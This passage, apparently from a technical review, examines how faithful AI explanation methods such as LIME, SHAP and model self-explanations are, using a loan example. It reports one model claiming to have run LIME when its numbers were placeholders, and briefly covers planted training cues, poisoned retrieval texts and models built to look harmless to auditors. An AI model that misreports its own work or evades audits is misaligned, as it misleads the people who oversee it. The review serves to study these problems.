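Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, obtained a similar result with photos of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on photos with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some on photos with a watermark on half of each animal, and some on photos without watermarks. The first group's accuracy measure fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, so those networks had learned to use it. But all five explanation methods highlighted the watermark for all three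 groups. Whether the test photo had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance the methods gave it, while whether the watermark had indicated the animal in training explained at most 3%. The heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

All five methods, including Gradient SHAP, need white-box access. Exact SHAP scores computed from queries have some protection, because they are zero for any feature whose removal never changes the output. This protection is incomplete for images, since covering a watermark with a grey patch adds a new shape to the photo, and the network may respond to that shape.

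*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) tests whether LIME can distinguish a name that misleads a model from harmless names. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge film reviews, and planted one actor's name in a few positive reviews and another's in a few negative ones. Although such names appeared in only 0.3% of the training set, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. The researchers then checked whether each explanation method gave this name larger scores than a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two about as well as a white-box method the researchers built for this purpose, and better than Integrated Gradients. It was less good at leaving a clear gap between the two sets of scores, which a user needs to choose a threshold without knowing the answer. LIME also took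 3,000 runs of the model per review, compared with one for the white-box method.

This cue is more realistic than an invented word because it is an ordinary name and the rest of the review also affects the model's prediction. LIME's success suggests that people can use it to confirm or dismiss a suspicion about a particular word, even when the word is only part of what the model uses.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a false positive. Suppose the income on a loan file includes a one-off bonus unrelated to repayment, and another field gives the size of the bonus. A good model will subtract the bonus from the income. The bonus field alone does not help predict whether the borrower will repay, but changing it changes the model's estimate. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises popular attribution methods for giving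 importance to suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, correct for suppressors by transforming the weights of a surrogate such as LIME's, and report fewer false positives on a benchmark with known answers.

The correction suits a scientist who wants to know which features carry information about repayment. But for someone who wants to know what the model responds to, a score for the bonus field is not a mistake, and removing it would make the explanation less faithful to the model's behaviour.

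### Planted passages in a language model's prompt

With a language model, experimenters can plant a text in the prompt instead of a pattern in the training data. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the texts in a long prompt that led to a particular answer. In a test with PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds false texts to the documents a model retrieves, it identified 89% of the planted texts.

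TracLLM works by perturbation and needs the probability of the answer. To find the five most important of 200 texts, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats the last three steps until each remaining group is a single text.

Leave-one-out can miss a planted text when a genuine one supports the same answer, just as it could miss the two sentences about the fall in income. If the model gives the answer only when at least one of the texts is present, both score 0. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5, the average of 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. TracLLM averages only the largest changes, such as the top 20%, so each text scores 1. The scores no longer add up to the total effect, but that matters little to someone looking for the texts responsible for the answer. An irrelevant text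 may also get a high score if a few of its changes are large by chance.

A language model may also know the answer already. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) built 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages of background. Three passages came from documents they had used to train the models further (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3), and three came from documents they had held back. They then used the scores of four methods to guess which passages the model had already learned. For this test, they used only questions that the model could answer without any passages after the extra training but not before.

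The guesses were right close to 50% of the time, and the best method reached 52%. The extra training also changed which passages ranked highest. The rankings before and after it had an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Three of the methods, ContextCite, TracLLM and AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out), use the probability of the answer, while TokenShapley uses the model's internal states.

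Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful because they hold that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That goes too far for behavioural faithfulness, since a low score correctly predicts that removing a passage will change little if the model no longer needs it. The experiment does show that a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content. A lender should not conclude that a passage from its lending rules is irrelevant just because it scores near zero. The known answer is also less firm here than with a planted word, because the experiment establishes where each passage came from but not whether the model used it for this particular answer.

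One of the tests in *TokenShapley* (2025) gives the model a list of randomly generated keys and values and asks for the value that belongs to one key. The model cannot have learned that value in training, so the correct source is certain, but looking up a value is much simpler than judging a loan file. Open-ended answers usually have no known source, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses the judgments of large language models as its reference and calls the result plausibility.

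### From planted cues to real ones

Planted cues are usually simpler than what a large model learns by itself. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic tests, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real data and networks. Bastings and colleagues found that success with one invented word doesn't carry over even to two. A method that passes an easy test may therefore fail on a real model, where a cue may be spread over many words or depend on the style of a text. A failure is more informative, because the experimenters know the cue was there and the model used it. But it is evidence against the method only for the settings and type of model tested, as the results for Integrated Gradients show.

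Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run before explaining the actual model. A lender would train a similar model on its own files with a planted cue, and check that its chosen method and settings find the cue. It could train another model in which the same cue is harmless, to measure false alarms. This would take extra training runs and may be impossible for a lender that rents a proprietary language model.

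Relying on a test with a known answer also means assuming that nobody is trying to hide anything. People can build models that look harmless in perturbation-based explanations, so an auditor who has reason to distrust a model's developer cannot treat an explanation that shows no problems as proof that the model is sound.

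## Tests on language models whose workings are unknown

A lender that rents a commercial language model cannot retrain it on files with a planted branch code, so it cannot check an explanation against a known cause. It can still test what the explanation implies. If the sentence about falling income has the highest score, removing it should change the model's answer more than removing most other sentences. Many tests on language models take this form.

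### Deleting the words that score highest

Researchers often use two measures from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when we delete the top-scored words. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only those words:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | R alone)

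Here x is the text, y is the model's answer and R is the set of words with the highest scores. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, despite the name. The sentence "This is not bad" illustrates both. The model scores it 0.8, and the score is 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.5 with neither.

| Words the explanation names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
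|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0 |

The model needs both "not" and "bad" to call "This is not bad" positive, but the explanation that names both words scores worst on comprehensiveness. Deleting both returns the model to a neutral score, while deleting only "not" leaves "This is bad", which lowers the score further. The explanation with both words correctly scores better on sufficiency, but in a long text, an explanation that named every word would score just as well. Researchers therefore fix the number of words in advance or average over several numbers.

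More seriously, both measures test the model on the same kind of damaged text that LIME and SHAP use to calculate their scores. Suppose that deleting the label "Income:" from a loan file leaves a number with no stated meaning, and that this makes the model less likely to refuse the loan. LIME will give the label a high score, and a comprehensiveness test will confirm that score because it makes nearly the same deletion. The score correctly predicts how the model responds to a damaged file, but real applicants don't submit such files. The test also favours methods that work by deletion over those that don't. A program that tried every possible deletion and reported the most damaging one would, by definition, get the best comprehensiveness score.

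Two safeguards are to compare the effects with those of deleting random words, and to damage the text less. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, reject complete removal as inaccurate and use "soft" versions of both tests, which randomly blank out some of the numbers that represent each word. These versions need white-box access, so the lender could not run them on a rented model. When the researchers tried eight explanation methods on a small film-review classifier, a white-box method called DeepLIFT did best on the soft tests, while SHAP agreed best with human annotators. SHAP's charts would therefore have looked the most convincing, although they were not the most faithful by these measures.

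### What the deletion tests found

In an early experiment, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) tested whether LIME gets worse as models grow. Their paper, *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, covers four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a language model trained to choose labels, on three tasks. In MNLI and e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoS-e, it answers common-sense questions with five possible answers. The table gives comprehensiveness for 100 texts per task, combined over deletions of 10%, 30% and 50% of the words.

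| Task | Smallest model (22 million weights) | Largest model (304 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.785 | 0.823 |
| e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.778 |
| CoS-e | 0.304 | 0.391 |

Heyen and colleagues read this as a sign that LIME is more faithful for larger models. The standard errors are around 0.02, so only the CoS-e difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Even that difference may arise because the larger model is more confident in its answers, since the probability of an answer can drop further when it starts higher.

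The overlap between LIME's top words and the words that people had marked did not increase with model size. The researchers took this as evidence that LIME did not match the model's decision process. That doesn't follow, because a model can become more accurate by using words that people would not mark.

Their most useful finding is that comprehensiveness was generally lower for neutral pairs of sentences, where neither sentence follows from or contradicts the other, than for contradictions. The researchers suggest that this is because deleting the important words from a neutral pair often leaves another neutral pair. A loan model could behave similarly. If it declines any file that contains too little information, deleting the reasons for a refusal will produce another refusal, and a correct explanation will fail the test.

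These models are very different from current ones. The largest has 304 million weights, while large open models now have hundreds of billions, and DeBERTaV3 outputs a label instead of generating text.

Researchers still run such tests on models of that size. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, used LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved. They wanted to know whether training the model to avoid stereotypes would also change how faithful its explanations were. They ran Kernel SHAP on 200 cases, kept the top-scored tokens, masked the rest and measured the change in the model's probabilities. They trained each version of the model five times and averaged the results:

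| Share of tokens kept | Ordinary model, SHAP | Ordinary model, Integrated Gradients | Retrained model, SHAP | Retrained model, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.170 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.180 | 0.257 |

Lower values are better here, so the retraining made the explanations worse by this measure. It also did not reduce the differences in how the model treated cases that mention particular groups. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot use the quality of explanations as a stand-in for fairness, and their results support this.

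The figures are less convincing as a measure of faithfulness. For the ordinary model, keeping about 50 tokens of a full-length input works hardly better than keeping five. The first five may carry almost all of the information, or the model may give much the same output for any text that consists mostly of masks. Testing five random tokens would help to distinguish these possibilities. The retrained model's results make the second more likely, since keeping more of the supposedly important text moves its output further from the original.

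The researchers acknowledge that masked text is unnatural input and that the agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients removes only part of this worry. The SHAP scores have a further problem, because the researchers used 128 changed copies per case, which is too few for a regression to determine separate scores for up to 512 tokens without further assumptions.

### Scoring teachers with larger models

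*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) included much larger models. Each model read a transcript of 15 minutes of a primary-school mathematics lesson and rated the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight small models for the task and used SHAP to score each sentence. They also prompted nine larger open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion weights, to rate the lessons and list the ten sentences that had mattered most. They then deleted those ten sentences one at a time. The table shows the average fall in the rating per deletion for six of the models.

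| Model | Source of the ranking | Top-ranked sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model's own list | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own list | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model's own list | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Both kinds of ranking usually beat random deletion, so both contain some information about the models. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but their averages alone don't show this, since the mean fall per deletion is 0.018 over the eight models with SHAP and 0.017 over the nine with their own lists. SHAP looks better after allowing for how much each model's ratings vary. Ten deletions moved DeBERTaV3 large's ratings by about 30% of their standard deviation, and Mistral Small's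 by about 4%.

Swapping the lists gives a more direct comparison. Deleting the sentences that the large models had listed changed the small models' ratings much less than deleting the SHAP sentences did. SHAP had an advantage here because it had calculated its scores from the small models' outputs. More surprisingly, deleting the top SHAP sentence for a small model often caused a large immediate change in a large model's rating, even though SHAP had never used the large model's outputs.

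The researchers ran SHAP only on the small models, so the experiment does not show how well it explains the large ones. The models also rated lessons poorly. The best small model was off by 0.96 points on average, exactly the error that results from giving every lesson the same typical rating, and the large models did worse. An explanation of such a rating can be faithful to the model but reveals little about teaching. The researchers add that deleting sentences breaks up a conversation and may disturb large models more than small ones. Of these models, Qwen3 235B is closest to the open models of late 2026, though newer ones have overtaken it.

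### When explanations disagree

People can run into problems with explanations without running a formal test, because different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such explanations. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

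The interviewees cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign, but almost all of them considered the sizes of the scores incomparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. To see how they work, imagine that LIME and SHAP give these top four features for a refused loan:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (lowers the estimate) | Income (lowers) |
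| 2 | Debt (lowers) | Debt (raises) |
| 3 | Loan amount (lowers) | Years in job (raises) |
| 4 | Loan purpose (raises) | Loan amount (lowers) |

- *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that appear in both lists. Three of the four do, so it is 0.75.
- *Rank agreement* also requires the same position. Only income and debt qualify, so it is 0.5.
- *Sign agreement* requires the same sign but not the same position. Income and loan amount qualify, so it is 0.5.
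- *Signed rank agreement* requires both. Only income qualifies, so it is 0.25.
- *Pairwise rank agreement* looks at features the user has chosen and counts how many pairs of them come in the same order. For income, debt and loan amount it is 1.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of all the features, or of a chosen set, and runs from −1 to 1.

So the same two charts agree perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the measure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which tries to train models whose explanations agree, uses five of the six measures.

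Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlations were below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. The models used to compare the methods included decision trees and older neural networks, but no large language model.

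A more recent example from credit scoring, also without a language model, shows that two explanation methods can largely agree on which features matter but not on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features, but their rankings of those eight have a correlation of only 0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranks eleventh in SHAP. A lender could reasonably use either method to pick ten features to look into, but would have to choose between the methods before telling an applicant the main reason for a refusal. The paper advises against averaging the two rankings because the result would not be a consensus.

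Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the scores for "bad" in "This is not bad" showed. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same value function, baseline and changed copies. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. However, if one method gives different rankings on different runs with the same settings, that method is unstable.

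### How stable the explanations of language models are

Figures on agreement for language models are scattered and measure different things. In the teaching experiment, SHAP and a large model each listed ten sentences, and the lists shared one or two on average. Two random lists of ten from a transcript of 100 sentences would share one on average. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.06, but the two lists describe different models, so they did not have to match.

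Some variation in explanations comes from the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes an experiment with ten copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, each with slight random changes to the weights of its attention heads. Rankings of the tokens by attention score had an average correlation of 0.64 between copies. The experiment did not test LIME or SHAP scores, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. Still, the result suggests that a lender should recalculate its explanations after a provider updates a model, even if the update looks minor.

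Other variation comes from the explanation method. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that Kernel SHAP's scores varied noticeably between runs, partly because of small changes to the input and the background data, while Integrated Gradients stayed fairly stable. Integrated Gradients should vary less because it follows a fixed path instead of sampling combinations of words, and its stability doesn't show that its scores are correct.

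None of these experiments measures how often the top-ranked sentence changes when someone reruns SHAP on the same file and the same large model. A lender could check by running SHAP twice, which takes twice as many queries. If the two rankings differ, the lender needs more queries before acting on either one.

### Comparing the scores with evidence from inside the model

A white-box method can partly check a model-agnostic one. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares LIME with a version of Integrated Gradients that works on a layer inside the model. For each of 10,880 common-sense questions, the researchers ranked several written explanations of an answer by how well they matched the LIME scores, then by how well they matched the white-box scores. The same explanation came first in both rankings only about a fifth of the time.

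The researchers also trained models to write explanations that matched one method's scores. The improvement mostly disappeared when they measured it with another method. A developer who trained a model to give explanations that agree with LIME could therefore believe the model had become more honest about its reasoning, even though a test with Integrated Gradients would show little change.

This comparison cannot show which method is right, because Integrated Gradients results depend on the baseline, just as SHAP's do. In the legal experiment, the retraining made explanations from both methods worse, but the researchers judged both with the same masking test.

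To test process faithfulness more directly, researchers would have to change the model's internal components and check whether the information those components carry comes from the words with high scores. None of the whole-prompt experiments described above does this, so their results concern behavioural faithfulness, even where the researchers write about the model's "decision process".

### Asking the model to explain itself

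A language model can also write a self-explanation when asked. This takes a single call, which may appeal to a lender that would otherwise pay for hundreds of queries. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* proposes a check. If a model lists certain words as important, it should not be able to give the same answer without them. The results differed by type of explanation, model and task.

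Some researchers use SHAP as the standard instead. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, extended the LendingClub comparison to four open models with 3 billion to 9 billion weights and to three tasks: predicting company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on the prediction. They correlated the feature's values with its SHAP scores over 250 cases, and counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive and below −0.1 as negative.

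| Model | Match with SHAP | Match when the model also gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random answers would match about 33% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models are poorly aware of how they make predictions and suggest that the models judge features by their names, such as "profit" or "liabilities".

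The wording of the question weakens this conclusion. The models were asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", with no mention of their own estimates. A model might correctly answer that high debt makes bankruptcy more likely but not use debt that way in its predictions. The mismatch would then show a failure to apply correct information, which is a different fault from misreporting its own reasoning. The models also performed poorly on the tasks, with average ROC-AUC scores from 0.53 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

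AlMarri and colleagues also compared the language models' SHAP scores with those of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is a standard model for tabular data. The signs agreed for only 55% to 60% of features. This shows that the language models and LightGBM treat the features differently, but not whether SHAP is faithful to either. As of late 2026, all four language models are small and old, even for open models.

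SHAP is also used in CC-SHAP, a test that compares how much each part of the input contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. If the two patterns diverge, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used CC-SHAP and other tests to measure how faithfulness changes under quantization, the common practice of storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They tested six open models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. Faithfulness fell by at most 3.9% on average, a modest drop, but the effect varied enough between settings that they recommend testing a quantized model before using its explanations. The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, are several releases old.

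### A test that self-explanations mostly lose

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares self-explanations with model-agnostic methods on the same models. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops' catalogues. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, including invented books and car parts that the models could not have seen in training. For the self-explanations, they prompted each model to score the fields or words of the records and to write a changed pair that would reverse its answer.

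They compared these with three methods designed for this task. LEMON fits a linear surrogate, much as LIME does. MINUN searches for the shortest edits that reverse the answer. CERTA finds another record for which the model gives a different answer and copies its values into the original, one field after another, until the answer changes. A field gets a high score if it is often among those copied when the answer changes.

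To test the scores, the researchers removed growing shares of the top-scored fields or words, from 10% to 90%, and tracked the model's F1, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false matches. Their faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better, because F1 should drop early if the top-scored fields or words are the ones the model relies on. For counterfactuals, they measured validity, the share that actually reversed the model's answer.

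| Measure | Self-explanations | Model-agnostic and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness score, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Validity of counterfactuals, whole fields | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |

The differences between self-explanations and the model-agnostic methods were all statistically significant. Self-explanations also changed with the prompt. The models were given a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten worked examples. Across these prompts, the rankings from Claude and Llama often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, while ChatGPT-5's averaged about 0.6.

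None of the models had used a recognised procedure to calculate its scores. When the researchers asked the models for their method, ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formula, though it sometimes admitted that the numbers were placeholders. Claude said that it had not run LIME and described a rule of thumb that compared the fields of the two records. Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next.

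Claude's self-explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, unless the prompt included worked examples. With the plain prompt, the faithfulness score differed by about 0.47 between right and wrong answers. This is a problem for auditors, who most need explanations of wrong answers. The model-agnostic methods did about equally well for right and wrong answers.

But the tests favor the methods that won. LEMON calculates its scores by removing features, and the faithfulness test also removes features. CERTA returns a counterfactual only after the model has reversed its answer, so repeating the query should almost always give the reversed answer, and CERTA's validity was 1 on every dataset. This helps a user who wants a change that works, but it does not show that CERTA better explains why the model answered as it did. The faithfulness test may also give better scores to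 rankings that quickly make the records unreadable, since a model that answers "no match" to every damaged pair has an F1 of zero.

The researchers also ranked the fields by the average score of their words and compared this ranking with the one from scoring whole fields. For CERTA, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 on ChatGPT-5, 0.21 on Llama and 0.35 on Claude. For self-explanations it was often close to zero. Averaging explains some of the mismatch, because it can dilute the score of one decisive word, such as a model number, in a long title. Even so, a user who moves from fields to words for more detail may get a different account of the decision rather than a more detailed version of the same one.

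The main drawback of the model-agnostic methods was their cost, so Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid called ELLMER. It collects self-explanations from the three prompts, keeps the features they mention most often and runs a model-agnostic method on only those features. ELLMER with CERTA came within about 0.01 of the faithfulness score of CERTA alone, and the hybrid cut costs by up to a factor of ten. Such a close score would be unlikely if self-explanations bore no relation to the features the model uses. Self-explanations seem to be better at narrowing the search for important features than at scoring them accurately.

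Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5 are much closer to the models in use in late 2026 than any others in the tests so far, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024.

### A test that self-explanations pass

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by testing whether a self-explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The test has four steps:

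1. A model answers a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second real case that differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model predicts the first model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

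Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because the second case comes from real data, the result does not depend on how a model responds to text with parts missing.

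The gain varied widely by topic. It was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

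Self-knowledge also accounts for little of the gain. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. These replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points were consistent across all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. The researchers also write that external explanation methods cannot replicate this advantage, but they tested only explanations from language models that had seen one answer, whereas SHAP or CERTA would have queried the model many times.

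The leading models in this experiment were at most about a year old in late 2026, but their makers have already replaced them with new major versions. The researchers found no clear trend with size among the proprietary models that would let us predict how the newer ones would do.

The two experiments look contradictory only if faithfulness is a single quantity:

| | Teofili and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues |
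|---|---|---|
| Form of the self-explanation | Scores for fields or words, or a changed pair of records | Ordinary prose |
| Cases used for the test | Records with parts removed or edited | Real cases that differ in one or two features |
| Sign of a good explanation | Accuracy collapses, or the answer reverses | Another model predicts the next answer better |
| Compared with | LEMON, MINUN and CERTA | No explanation, or another model's explanation |

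A rule written by a model can help a reader even if the model can't score each word accurately. A ranking that finds the most damaging deletions may not help anyone predict what happens when an applicant's income rises by $2,000. The prediction test is closer to what an applicant or loan officer needs to know, while the deletion test is closer to what an engineer needs to find the passage that triggered an answer.

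Neither experiment gave the predicting models a SHAP chart or a CERTA counterfactual, so we don't know whether either would help them predict answers to real cases better than prose does. A lender could run this comparison on its own files just by querying its model. It would need pairs of similar applications, the model's answers to both, and a person or a second model to make predictions with each kind of explanation.

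## Experiments with people who use the explanations

A SHAP chart beside a model's estimate could help loan officers predict how the model would treat a similar application, or judge whether the borrower will repay. They might also simply like having it. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, and explanations that improve one often leave the others unchanged.

An officer who can already see the model's estimate needs to know whether it is wrong, and gains nothing from being able to predict it. An officer can also make better decisions by copying an accurate model without understanding it.

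### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran prediction tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They explained two small neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The main test had four steps:

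1. Participants studied 16 inputs, along with the correct labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations.
4. They made their predictions for the new inputs a second time.

In another version, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted what the model would do with an edited copy of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In both versions, the researchers chose inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise participants could have scored well by giving the correct label and ignoring the model.

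Without explanations, participants correctly predicted about 71% of the outputs for records and 63% for reviews. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added, with 95% margins of error. It also shows how well participants thought the explanations revealed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Method | Gain, records | Gain, reviews | Rating, records | Rating, reviews |
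|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.36 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 4.99 | 3.86 |
| Step-by-step edits that reverse the output | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 4.61 | 3.85 |
| Comparison with a typical example | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.20 | 4.45 |
| All four combined | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 5.10 | 4.47 |

The first three methods are model-agnostic. The fourth relies on a neural network built to compare inputs with stored examples.

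Only LIME's gain on records is clearly above zero, and even that could be due to chance. If none of the explanations had any effect, at least one of ten comparisons would still have roughly a 40% chance of passing the usual 5% test. Practice may also have contributed, since no group repeated the test without explanations, although the small gains for most methods suggest that it didn't add much. The margins of error are wide enough that the other methods may also have produced useful improvements.

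Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped, though they could not rule out a modest link. LIME had the highest rating for reviews but raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point. In the test with edited copies of reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

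In one example of a failed explanation, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Its output became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The anchor for the original sentence was the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence. LIME's top five words included all three that were replaced, but each had a weight of less than 0.04, so the edits seemed unlikely to matter much. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right. The anchor may have been accurate, but it covered too few inputs, and LIME's weights were misleading about this edit.

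These networks were tiny by current standards. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) lists later prediction tests for language models. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested self-explanations. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the test to generated text and found that explanations helped more with skill-based tasks than with knowledge-based ones. Some researchers, including Mayne and colleagues, use a second language model to make the predictions, but that model may predict the answer without using the explanation. These studies don't show whether people would predict a large language model's answers better with a LIME or SHAP chart.

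### Deciding with a model's help

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need a comparison group that sees the model's output without the explanation. Otherwise they may credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a further problem with eight earlier experiments, in which explained recommendations improved people's performance but the model alone would have done better. In an experiment on loan defaults, for instance, people with a model's help scored 0.68 on a scale where unaided people scored 0 and the model alone scored 1.

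Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 per condition, to judge beer reviews, book reviews or answer LSAT logic questions. For the reviews, the model was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, and LIME chose which words to highlight. People wrote the explanations for the LSAT questions, so that part did not test a model-agnostic method.

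| Who judged the beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People who saw the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer | 88% |

People working with the model were more accurate than either alone, but the highlights added nothing. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and the other two tasks gave the same result. In case LIME's choices were the problem, Bansal and colleagues then tried phrases that one of them had picked by hand as the most convincing evidence. These did not significantly improve accuracy either.

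Crowd workers may have little reason to study an explanation, so trials with professionals are important. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reports an experiment with fraud analysts, real transactions and a fraud detection model that was already in use. The analysts reviewed transactions first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation too. The explanations came from LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, or TreeInterpreter, a white-box method.

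The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the model's score made them less accurate, and adding any of the three explanations recovered only part of the loss. Some of that recovery may have come from practice, because the explanations came last. A company that compared the explanations only with the score would conclude that they worked, although its analysts would have caught more mistakes without the model. The company might still accept lower accuracy in return for faster reviews.

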